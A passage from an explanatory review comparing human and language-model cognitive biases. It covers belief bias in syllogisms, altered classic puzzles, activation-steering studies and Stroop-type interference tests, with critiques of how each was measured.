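With steps of one, GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% of the problems at high reasoning effort and 89.3% at low effort, so the amount of reasoning matters. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code, so it is unclear how the models overcame the counting problem. The problems had also been public for at least two years, so some models may have seen them in training. Without a test on the ordinary alphabet, we can't tell how much the shuffling lowered each model's score, though for GPT-5.4 the drop can be at most a few points.

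Some of the low scores may partly reflect marking that counted valid alternative answers as wrong. On problems that require repairing a faulty sequence with steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. GPT-4 with code had scored 0 out of 10 on the same type, but Webb and colleagues found that all ten of its answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39% of people's errors also followed a valid alternative rule.

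### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

The 2025 puzzle tests show more directly that reasoning models return to a familiar solution. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot, because the three groups always have different remainders when divided by 3. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, and each meeting takes one chameleon from two groups and adds two to the third, which shifts all three remainders in the same way. If all the chameleons were one colour, the two empty groups would both have remainder 0.

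Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, simplified 97 famous puzzles. In the chameleon puzzle, they changed 13 to 15, which makes the answer an easy yes because the 15 purple chameleons can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon. Their tests included reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. The models did well on the hard originals but poorly on the easy versions, where they often reused steps from the original solution.

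For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a version with the same easy logic in a different setting, such as football fans who switch teams when they meet. These versions serve as neutral items because their wording no longer resembles the famous puzzles. Every model did better on them, so the failures came at least partly from memory of the originals.

A reasoning model may identify a changed condition and then reinterpret it to fit the familiar problem. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits normally multiplies month after month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A model without special reasoning training answered correctly, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and calculated the usual growing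 sequence.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The models included ones that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released up to May 2025. They were nearly perfect on the original puzzles but did significantly worse than people on the variants. The best of five smaller open models solved no more than half. The researchers reworded a puzzle when a model gave a logically valid answer they hadn't intended, so they are less likely to have marked reasonable answers as wrong. Prompts that asked for more structured thinking improved the models' results but did not close the gap.

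In the base-9 addition test, Wu and colleagues told the model that the rule had changed, but these altered puzzles usually state the new detail without pointing out the change. A model that gives the old answer may have missed the change or taken it for a typo, so the test measures whether the model notices the change as well as whether it can follow it. People can miss unannounced changes too. Luchins's participants kept using a practised method on water-jar problems that had a shortcut. To test instruction-following more fairly, researchers could tell the model that the puzzle differs from the famous one and compare the results with those from the unannounced version.

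## Do models show belief bias on logic problems?

Like people, language models accept arguments with believable conclusions too readily, at least when they answer without reasoning first. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They gave people and models the same set of new problems, written because models may have seen the classic ones in training.

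The first version of the paper tested only models. The 2024 journal version adds results from 985 people in the UK, most of whom answered one question from each of three tasks. Its five models, from 2022 and 2023, are Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 (an instruction-tuned version of the larger PaLM 2), and GPT-3.5.

### The same problems for people and models

The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then". The options were "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in the real world, and "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows from the premise. People and models were mostly right, and believability had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of either.

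The probabilities the models assigned to answers did show an effect, with the chosen answer favoured by a smaller margin when the correct conclusion contradicted common knowledge. The margin also tended to be smaller on problems that took people longer.

Syllogisms produced a clear effect on accuracy. Consider two arguments:

- Every student reads. Some readers write essays. So some students write essays.
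- Every student reads. Some readers are professors. So some students are professors.

Both syllogisms are invalid for the same reason: the readers in the second premise might not include any students. People are much more likely to accept the first. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and all five models were significantly more accurate on congruent syllogisms than on incongruent ones. The main error was accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises.

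Validity affected most models' answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable, the same interaction that Evans and colleagues found in 1983. The interaction was significant in people, the larger PaLM 2 model, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model showed no sign of it and answered mostly by believability. If a system ignored logic completely, believability would affect its answers equally on valid and invalid arguments, so these two models probably lack the interaction because they are weak at logic, not because they have a different kind of bias.

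Syllogisms about invented things served as neutral items. People and models leaned slightly towards calling these valid, but Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly. Some of these two models' acceptance of invalid arguments therefore came from a response bias unrelated to belief.

Among syllogisms of the same type, those that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for models. This correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. A rough conversion of the reported test statistic puts it at about 0.26, which would account for only about 7% of the variation between problems.

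When Lampinen and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt, the overall results stayed much the same. Flan-PaLM 2 also performed much like the model it was built from, so instruction tuning had not removed the bias. Solved examples improved accuracy a little, but the bias remained.

### Where models and people differ

The third task, the *Wason selection task*, measures a content effect other than belief bias. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the two cards that could prove the rule wrong. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 3 could.

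People find the task easier when the rule is realistic, such as one requiring passengers travelling abroad to have shown a passport. In this study, people did not do significantly better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on realistic rules. All five models also did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though in two of them the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

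The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, and they made different errors. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, here D and 3. Models made this error less often, but they more often chose a card like F, to which the rule does not apply. This difference in errors is somewhat uncertain because the models' errors changed with the scoring method, and one alternative method made them look more like human errors in some cases.

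Eisape, Tessler and colleagues reported that the larger PaLM 2 models were more logical than people on syllogisms in *A systematic comparison of syllogistic reasoning in humans and language models* (2024). Even the largest model was sensitive to the order of the terms, which is irrelevant to validity. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) describe this sensitivity as a bias related to the content effect but distinct from it, because it concerns the argument's structure rather than its subject.

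### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, define a content-effect score, CE, as the mean of two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½ × [(valid, believable − valid, unbelievable) + (invalid, unbelievable − invalid, believable)]

A score of 1 means that believability decides every answer, 0 means that it gives no overall advantage, and a negative score means that it works in the opposite direction.

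In the first experiment of Evans and colleagues, people were right on 92% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 46% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference of 46 points. On invalid arguments, they were right 92% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable and 8% when it was believable, a difference of 84 points. The mean of the two differences is 65 points, so CE is 0.65.

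The next table compares results from all three 1983 experiments with those of two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-32B (2024) and Qwen3-14B (2025). It shows the percentage of correct answers, which for invalid arguments is 100 minus the acceptance rate.

| Who answered | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Experiment 1 | 92% | 46% | 8% | 92% | 0.650 |
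| People, Experiment 2 | 86% | 62% | 34% | 87% | 0.385 |
| People, Experiment 3 | 91% | 53% | 33% | 94% | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100% | 60.9% | 67.5% | 98.0% | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | 98.7% | 93.1% | 86.7% | 100% | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 97.3% | 60.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-14B, chain of thought | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.017 |

The model figures come from the paper's full results. The main text gives slightly different scores with chain of thought, 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 for Qwen3-14B.

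These scores do not show that models are less biased than people, because the problems were different. Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Many had absurd premises, such as "All canines are cats", which may make it clearer that real-world knowledge does not apply. In their invalid arguments, no conclusion follows from the premises. In the invalid argument from the 1983 cigarette example, a conclusion does follow, but it is not the one given.

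In the 1983 study, believability affected people more on invalid arguments, and their typical mistake was to accept them. When the ten models in the 2025 study answered directly, believability affected nine of them more on valid arguments and the tenth about equally on both kinds. The most extreme was Qwen2.5-7B, whose typical mistake was to reject valid arguments. It accepted all of them when the conclusion was believable but only 28.7% when it was unbelievable.

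The measure of discriminability used in the human studies, d′, shows the same pattern. For Qwen3-14B answering directly, it is about 3.3 for believable conclusions and 2.2 for unbelievable ones. In the second 1983 experiment, people's d′ was higher for unbelievable conclusions, at about 1.4 compared with 0.7 for believable ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test people on their problems, so this reversal could come from the problems or from the models.

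Reasoning before answering reduced the effect in most models. Across the ten models, CE ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 with direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with chain of thought. Qwen3-32B, which had the least bias with direct answers, barely changed (0.063 to 0.064). The prompts told the models to answer "valid" if the conclusion logically followed, but did not warn them to ignore whether the conclusion was true.

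### How a model represents validity and plausibility

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called *activations*. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to judgments of validity and plausibility. They recorded the activations at the last token before the model's answer, and averaged them separately for the arguments it called valid and those it called invalid. The difference between the two averages is the validity direction:

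validity direction = mean activations for "valid" − mean activations for "invalid"

They found the plausibility direction in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true or false. To test a direction, they added it to the model's activations when the original answer was negative ("invalid" or "false") and subtracted it when the answer was positive. Doing this in the late layers reversed nearly every judgment, while doing it in the early layers had almost no effect.

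The directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with an average *cosine similarity* between 0.48 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two control directions, for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another, had similarities to validity between −0.17 and 0.13.

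A simplified example shows why this could cause belief bias. Suppose a model labels an argument valid if its position along the validity direction is above 0. An argument at −0.4 is therefore labeled invalid. The plausibility direction has a length of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the validity direction, so adding it moves the argument from −0.4 to 0.2, and the label changes to "valid". If the two directions were at right angles, adding the plausibility direction would leave the argument at −0.4.

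Bertolazzi and colleagues found that adding or subtracting the plausibility direction reversed many judgments of validity, and that doing the same with the validity direction reversed many judgments of plausibility. In nine of the ten models, this crossover changed more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed at most about 50%.

Models with more similar directions tended to show more belief bias. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, CE was about 0.06 higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, controlling for whether the model used chain of thought.

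Part of that correlation may come from how the researchers found the validity direction. They grouped arguments by the model's answers, and a biased model labels believable arguments valid more often than unbelievable ones. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that about 67% of the arguments it labeled valid had believable conclusions, compared with 38% of those it labeled invalid. The difference between the group averages would then include some plausibility.

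But this cannot explain most of the similarity. With chain of thought, the two groups were almost balanced, at about 53% and 49%, and the directions were still about as similar as before across the ten models. The two directions may also share a general tendency towards approval, since "valid" and "true" are both ways of saying yes. The control tasks, which ask for labels such as "harmless" and "hypernym", do not completely rule this out.

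The similarity also doesn't explain why chain of thought helps, since it reduced the bias without making the directions less alike. Chain of thought may help because it moved the activations for valid and invalid arguments further apart. If this puts an argument further from the boundary between the two answers, the same effect of plausibility would be less likely to change the result. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this, and they examined only the activations just before the answer, not those during the reasoning.

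### Reducing the bias from inside

Bertolazzi and colleagues also built a *debiasing vector*. They averaged the activations over the validity problems, subtracted the average over the plausibility problems, and multiplied the result by 1.5. Adding this vector to the activations should shift the model toward judging validity rather than truth.

At the best layer, the vector reduced CE from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. But accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model made almost as many mistakes as before, spread more evenly between congruent and incongruent arguments. For Qwen3-14B, the paper reports a rise from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% is identical to the model's accuracy with chain of thought in the main text, so it may be a copying error.

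Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for the steps that produce a logical conclusion in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2025). A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a model that together carry out a task. As Akinfaderin and Diallo summarise the study, it identified a circuit with three stages for syllogisms. The circuit suppresses the *middle term*, the one that appears in both premises but not in the conclusion, and certain attention heads then carry the remaining information forward. (Attention heads are parts of a model that move information between positions in the text.)

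The argument "All poodles are dogs; all dogs are animals; therefore, all poodles are" should end in "animals". The middle term, "dogs", appears twice and would make a true sentence, but it would only repeat the first premise. Suppressing "dogs" makes the model more likely to answer "animals". This procedure works the same way whatever the terms are, but Kim and colleagues found that other attention heads, which carry world knowledge, interfere with it. On this account, a model can have a procedure for logic and still show belief bias.

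Neither study shows why the interference develops. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that valid arguments in ordinary text usually have true premises, so a model trained on it learns to associate validity with truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models might instead copy the mistakes people make when they write about unbelievable premises. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models on texts that differ in how often valid arguments have false premises and how often people make these mistakes.

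### The 2026 competition

In early 2026, SemEval, an annual workshop that sets shared tests for language technology, ran a competition to reduce the content effect in syllogisms. The main English test had 191 arguments of the same types as those in the training set. One training argument has the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and it concludes that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow. The final score lowered a system's accuracy according to its content effect:

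score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Many of the best systems used a language model only to translate. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the terms with letters, giving sentences such as "All B are A". An ordinary program then looked up the pattern in a list of the 24 valid forms. This system got every answer right and scored 100, as did systems from at least eight other teams. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another system with a perfect score that used the same kind of lookup.

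Further training also worked well. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with abstract placeholders in place of real things, and the model scored 96.3%.

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with lookup program | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Twelfth-placed team | 97.91% | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| Thirteenth-placed team | 99.48% | 1.06 | 57.68 |
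| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43% | 2.13 | 45.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after further training | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Qwen3-4B with logic solver | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |

The ranking is a poor measure of belief bias. The thirteenth-placed team had an accuracy of 99.48%, or one mistake in 191 answers, and lost 42 points for that mistake. The team above it made four mistakes but lost only about 4 points, presumably because the mistakes were spread evenly across the four types of argument.

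Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, analysed this problem. They simulated systems with no belief bias, which made mistakes at random, and compared them with the real entries. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. For an unbiased system, the expected content effect is approximately:

expected content effect = 200 × √(a(1 − a) / πN)

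Here *a* is accuracy as a proportion and *N* is the number of arguments of each type, about 48 in this test. An unbiased system that was right 98% of the time would have an expected content effect of about 2.3 and a score of about 45. Gemini 3 Flash on its own and the retrained Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same as this unbiased system, so their results are no evidence of belief bias.

The competition's content effect also differs from CE in that it ignores the direction of each difference and includes the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A system with a general response bias would therefore have a high content effect even if belief did not influence its answers.

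This happened when Akinfaderin and Diallo tested a *logic solver*, a program that checks by fixed rules whether a conclusion follows. Language models first translated the arguments into formulas, and translation mistakes usually made valid arguments look invalid. The solver was right on about 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones. The content effect was 26.3 points by the competition's formula, but about −0.02, or practically zero, by the definition Bertolazzi and colleagues used.

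The same check changes how to interpret the results of their main system. The system combined the votes of five classifiers based on Llama 4 and Qwen3 models, and used the solver to decide three-to-two votes. The solver raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3% and lowered the competition's content effect from 3.39 to 2.85. Akinfaderin and Diallo interpret this as a sign that close votes reveal belief bias. But the accuracies they report give the five classifiers a CE of only about 0.01 before the solver was used, so there was hardly any belief bias to remove.

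Belief bias was easier to see in a small model working alone. Kartáč and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B 500 of the training arguments. When the model judged them directly, it was right 84.2% of the time, with a content effect of 14.7. When it only translated them into formulas for a solver, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3. Translation helped only when the solver judged the formulas. When the model judged them itself, it did worst, with 79.2% accuracy and a content effect of 20.2.

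Some answers marked wrong were reasonable. Kartáč and colleagues found that wrong labels caused 10 of their system's 21 errors on the training arguments. Muhamad and colleagues give an example of plausibility bias in which Gemini 3 Flash accepted the argument "No bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; therefore, some vehicles are bikes." The official answer was "invalid", but the competition assumed that every category has at least one member, so the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion. Kartáč and colleagues describe a similar argument about birds as logically valid but not a proper syllogism, because its terms are not arranged as required.

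### Newer models and related tasks

Reasoning models now do very well on arguments that used to produce belief bias. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2026) tested models on valid Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (2025) answered up to about 99.7% correctly and Qwen3-32B about 99%, compared with about 80% for GPT-4o (2024). Accuracy still varied with the prompt and the amount of reasoning.

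Because every argument in that test was valid, a model could score 100% by always answering "valid". The result rules out a strong tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions, but it cannot show whether the models would reject invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The competition included both valid and invalid arguments, and Gemini 3 Flash did well on both when it answered alone. But in an earlier trial by the same team, the model's accuracy on arguments as originally worded was 92.1%, with a content effect of 10.6, more than twice what chance would predict. Rewriting the arguments in standard form raised accuracy to 98.95% and reduced the effect to 2.1. So even a recent model's results can depend on how researchers present the problem.

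Good results on syllogisms may not carry over to tasks in which a model has to revise a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models change their answers appropriately when new information conflicts with an earlier conclusion. It found a significant bias towards the earlier belief in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended reasoning suppressed that bias in Qwen3-32B, much as chain of thought reduced belief bias in most of the models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested.

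## Do models show Stroop-type interference?

Errors on a Stroop task are easier to attribute to the competing response than errors on a syllogism, because naming an ink colour takes almost no reasoning, while a syllogism takes some even when its conclusion is about invented things. Text-only models cannot see ink, so researchers have tried several substitutes. Wang's test is the closest to an instruction that contradicts learned expectations, because the prompt gives a familiar word a temporary meaning that competes with the word's usual associations.

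### Redefined words

The "doctor" item described earlier shows strong interference. The familiar word cut the odds of "forest" over "hospital" from about 17 million to 1 (e^16.64) to about 3,000 to 1.

Most items showed much less interference. Wang put 176 redefinitions into four prompt wordings and tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Average interference was positive in every model and ranged from 1.31 to 2.71, so the familiar word typically cut the odds by a factor of 4 to 15. The margin fell on 61% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model.

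If the prior causes the interference, a stronger prior should cause more of it. Wang measured the strength of each prior by giving the model a prompt with no redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and subtracting the log-probability of "forest" from that of "hospital". The last column of the table shows how much interference rose for each one-unit increase in this difference.

| Redefinition | Example | Prior favours | Average interference | Rise per unit of prior strength |
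|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | "tiny" | 1.16 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| Unrelated word | "apple" means "river" | "fruit" | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Another sense or name | "jaguar" means "car" | "animal" | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical sense | "thread" means "process" | "sewing" | 2.54 | 0.185 |

For unrelated words, a prior 10 units stronger was associated with about 2 more units of interference, or a further sevenfold cut in the odds. This is better evidence for the prior's influence than a low score would be, because prior strength predicts which items will show the most interference. The increase is fairly small, though. If the definition left the prior's influence intact, each extra unit of prior strength would reduce the margin by close to one unit, but here it reduced the margin by a fifth of a unit or less.

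The opposites are an exception. They gave the least interference and showed no clear link with prior strength, even though they look most like Stroop's colour words, since the two answers belong to the same category. Wang notes that the prompts for opposites asked for "a synonym of" the word, while the others asked for "a word related to" it. Another possible reason is that "small" is associated with "big" almost as strongly as with "tiny", so it may support the instructed answer as well as its rival.

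Across all the data, larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference. The averages for the five models that Wang tested both before and after instruction tuning suggest a more complicated pattern:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.31 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.71 | 1.72 |
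| Mistral, 7 billion | 2.67 | 2.26 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 2.33 | 1.31 |

Interference was higher after tuning in the two smallest models and lower in the other three. Before tuning, the larger Qwen and Gemma models had more interference than the smaller ones, as inverse scaling would predict, but after tuning they had less. This comparison covers only two families, with two sizes each, so it is at most weak evidence that size helps mainly once a model has learned to follow instructions.

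### Restoring the margin from inside the model

Wang then used *activation patching* to find out which parts of the prompt's internal representation matter. In this method, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes. The model first processes a neutral prompt, which might define "item" as "big" and ask for a synonym of "item". It then processes the conflict prompt, with "small" in place of "item", while the researcher replaces the activations at chosen words with those saved from the neutral run. The result is a recovery score:

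recovery = (patched margin − conflict margin) / (neutral margin − conflict margin)

If the margin is 2 in the conflict prompt and 6 in the neutral one, and patching raises the conflict margin to 5.8, recovery is (5.8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.95. A recovery of 1 means patching removed all the interference.

The patches covered three positions: the defined word ("small"), its new meaning ("big"), and the defined word where it recurs in the question. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, patching all three gave an average recovery of 0.92 to 1.06. Patching only the two occurrences of the defined word, in the same layer, gave 0.59 to 0.89.

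High recovery is partly a result of the method. The two prompts differ only at the defined word, so patching both of its occurrences in an early layer is close to replacing "small" with "item". Patching the new meaning, "big", is more informative, since the word is the same in both prompts and only the context changes its activations. When Wang took the activations for "big" from a different item and kept the other two patches the same, recovery fell in all 142 cases. Average recovery was negative in every model, meaning that the margin was lower on average than with no patch.

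In Gemma-2-2B, before instruction tuning, the matching patch lowered the score of the familiar answer by 3.72 and left that of the instructed answer almost unchanged. The patch with the borrowed activations lowered the familiar answer's score by 6.02 and the instructed answer's by 8.04. Weakening the familiar answer is therefore not enough if the new meaning is also lost.

The patch may have produced part of this result just by bringing in the wrong word, since the item that supplied the activations usually had a different new meaning, such as "cold". Wang acknowledges that ruling this out would require items that share a meaning. The patching also cannot explain why stronger priors interfere more, because all the patched items were opposites, the one kind of item for which prior strength made no clear difference.

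### Colour words described in text

Other researchers keep the colour words but describe the ink colour in text. A congruent item in *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) consists of an instruction to respond with the ink colour, followed by a statement that the word "RED" is printed in red ink.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *CogBattery*, as one of 13 psychological tasks they gave to 54 open models from 23 families. The models ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and all but three answered without reasoning first. The researchers compared the models' results with data from about 520 people who had done an ordinary Stroop task.

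| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, congruent | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct, incongruent | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Drop | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Answered with the word, incongruent | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Models answered with the word itself in about 84% of their errors on incongruent items (37.6 of 44.5 points), so most of these errors were not random. Every model family made more of these errors than people did.

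It was much smaller in the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more. Their accuracy dropped by about 9 points, 4.3 more than people's, and three of the nine had a larger drop than the human average. The uncertainty range for the difference is wide, from 3 points less than people to 14 points more. Across models of all sizes, Hou and colleagues found no reliable decline in interference as size increased. Some large models clearly handle the task well, but it is less certain that their size is the reason.

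The comparison with people is rough because no people were tested on the text version. Conflict also mostly slows people down, and these accuracy figures don't measure response time.

A bigger difficulty is that the human effect arises because people have more practice reading words than naming ink colours, and presenting the task as text removes that difference. The model reads both the word and the ink colour, so when it answers wrongly it has picked the wrong one of two written colours. Nobody has measured which of the two its training favours. The results are good evidence that a competing word can displace the instructed answer, but weaker evidence than Wang's that a prior is responsible.

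Some models may also have misunderstood the task. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 51 models that beat chance on congruent items, and the excess remained. But a model that answers with the written word regardless of the instruction also gets congruent items right, so beating chance on them does not show that a model understood the task.

### Flanker tasks

In a *flanker task*, people respond to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. With arrows written as text, conflicting neighbours lowered the models' accuracy by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the 18 models that beat chance when the neighbours matched, the drop was 32 points larger than people's. Many of the other models were probably close to guessing throughout, which would leave little room for interference to lower their accuracy.

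*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) asked models to respond to the middle letter of a string. The letters X and C called for one key and B and V for another, so the right response to "BBCBB" was the key for C. Models were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same key, but got only 40% to 60% right when the outer letters called for a different key from the middle one. A model that always followed the outer letters would have scored zero on those strings, so the models were not simply doing the wrong task. Models receive text in tokens that can span several letters, which may make the middle letter hard to pick out, so some of the errors may be failures of reading rather than control.

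The published version, de Langis (2026), reports that models mostly exceeded typical human scores on working memory. These high scores were not accompanied by better performance on the other executive tasks, and reasoning models often did not fully overcome the weakness on those tasks.

### Lists of coloured words

Models that accept pictures can take a test close to the original. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025 preprint; revised version in PNAS Nexus, June 2026) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on pictures of up to 40 coloured words. The models had to read the words or name their colours. Some lists were all congruent, some were all incongruent, and others mixed the two. Neutral lists used office words or strings of the letter X.

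GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both read the words almost perfectly, but they named the colours less accurately as the lists got longer. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives the paper's figures for lists in which every word was incongruent, meaning that it named a different colour from the one it was printed in. GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% correctly with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

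Models did even worse on mixed lists, where accuracy on incongruent items fell to nearly 0%, according to Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. News reports sometimes confuse mixed lists with incongruent ones. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, gives accuracies of 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on "incongruent" lists of 40 words, but these are probably the results for mixed lists.

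The models had gone back to reading the words instead of naming the colours. If they had lost their place in the list or been guessing, they would still have named the right colour sometimes.

People, too, read the word more often when many items are congruent, although no healthy adult comes close to 0% correct. Models may also do so because they predict each answer from the ones before it. In a mixed list, the answers to congruent items fit word reading as well as colour naming, so after one or two slips the answers so far look like word reading. Nobody seems to have tested this, but showing the same words one at a time would be an easy way to do it.

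In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. TechRadar reports that they found only "slight" improvements. The test only partly addresses commenters' earlier objection that the main results came from outdated models, because stronger models have since replaced all three. There are no comparable results for the leading models of 2026.

### Could the models see the colours?

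A model that misnames a colour may have failed to follow the instruction or failed to register the colour. The strings of Xs help to separate these possibilities. The models named the colours of the Xs almost perfectly, as heise's *Stroop effect* also reports, so they could identify colours and keep their place in a list.

A string of Xs contains no readable word, so this control leaves open whether a readable word changes how the model encodes the picture. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of such a change in CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, called *embeddings*, and measures how well they match. The researchers showed it ten colour words, each in ten ink colours, and checked which sentence of the form "The text is written in red color"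 matched each picture best.

On incongruent pictures, CLIP matched the right word 97.8% of the time but the right ink colour only 20% of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the colour word, about 78% of its choices followed the ink. When the letters blended into the background and couldn't be read, all of its choices followed the ink. CLIP can evidently register colour, but it usually follows the word when the word is readable.

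The researchers also edited the embeddings. They subtracted the pattern for one word and added the pattern for another, which made the picture match the new word better than the old one every time. The same procedure with ink colours worked in only 37% of cases. The ink patterns were weaker than the word patterns and hard to tell apart. A larger model that receives its pictures through an encoder like this may get too little information about the colour, and better control over its answer could not make up for that.

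But this cannot be the whole explanation. Teker and colleagues also tested Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a 2024 model that answers questions about pictures, and its accuracy on the same kind of incongruent pictures ranged from 24% to 97% depending on how the request was worded. Since the model reached 97% with the best wording, it had the colour information nearly all the time, so its failures with other wordings arose later, when it interpreted the request or chose an answer.

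The instruction to "ignore the written word and answer ONLY the ink color" produced 31.1% correct answers, while a shorter question that did not mention ignoring anything produced 60.0%. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word in the instruction draws attention to it, but this is a guess. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a more emphatic instruction works better.

The other five picture-and-text models in the study, mostly from 2022 and 2023, were asked only "What color is the word in this image?" On incongruent pictures, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, and LLaVA, the best of the five, gave the ink colour alone in 54.4% of its answers. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that the question can also be read as asking which colour the word names, so these results are weaker evidence about whether models ignore instructions than the results for Qwen2-VL.

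### Do transformers lack executive control?

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that use a mechanism called attention to weigh the parts of their input against one another. Based on their lists, Patel and colleagues argue that this mechanism, despite its name, lacks what psychologists call executive control. Patel told Dolan that an instruction in a transformer reduces the weight of the automatic response but cannot block it, so interference builds up as the list grows.

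The experiment is better evidence that the models fail in this way than that their architecture is the cause. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both transformers, yet with 20 words one scored 22% and the other 76%. Something other than the basic architecture must explain that gap, whether training, size or the way each model processes pictures. An architectural limit might still exist at higher word counts, but tests of finished commercial models can't identify it, because their designs and training data are mostly secret.

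Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*. (This Wang is not the one who studied redefined words.) They tested 47 models on 4,410 items, including coloured words, flankers and photographs with misleading labels, such as a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". They also used "squared" versions of the tasks, which add a second conflict to each item.

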